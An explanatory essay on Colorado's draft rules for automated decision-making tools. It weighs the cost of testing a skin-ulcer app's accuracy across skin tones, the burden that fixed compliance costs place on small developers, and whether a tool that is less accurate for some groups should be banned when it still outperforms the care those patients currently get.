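Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that some of Colorado's draft requirements are unworkable. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and it complains that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost. Asking for an estimate is reasonable, since nobody can weigh the benefits of a rule against unknown costs, but a full estimate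 would also include what patients lose when a tool fails them.

Testing by group can be expensive if a company recruits people who rarely have the condition. To collect 250 photographs of ulcers on dark skin, it would need about 5,000 dark-skinned people if it recruited ordinary users, 5% of whom have an ulcer, but only about 500 at foot clinics where half of the patients have one. But ulcers at a clinic may be more advanced and easier to spot than those users would photograph at home, so the cheaper test could overstate the app's accuracy.

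Fixed costs are also harder on small developers. If testing and paperwork cost $100,000, a company with a million users spends 10 cents per user, while a community group with 10,000 users spends $10. Strict rules could eliminate the tools that communities build for themselves and leave the market to large companies. Governments could avoid some of this by paying for shared test photographs that any developer could use. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health care industry has asked HHS for help with evaluating AI tools.

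The most serious objection to banning every tool with unequal accuracy is that it could deprive the patients the ban was meant to protect of a tool that helps them. Suppose nurses in a county with few clinics find 30 of every 100 ulcers among Black patients, and an app would find 60. Banning the app because it finds 95 of every 100 on lighter skin would leave many of those ulcers undiscovered. In a county where nurses already find 80, replacing them with the app would mean missing 20 more ulcers in every 100. A regulator could allow the app in both counties if the company states its accuracy for each group, keeps working to close the gap, and never presents a negative result as a substitute for an examination.
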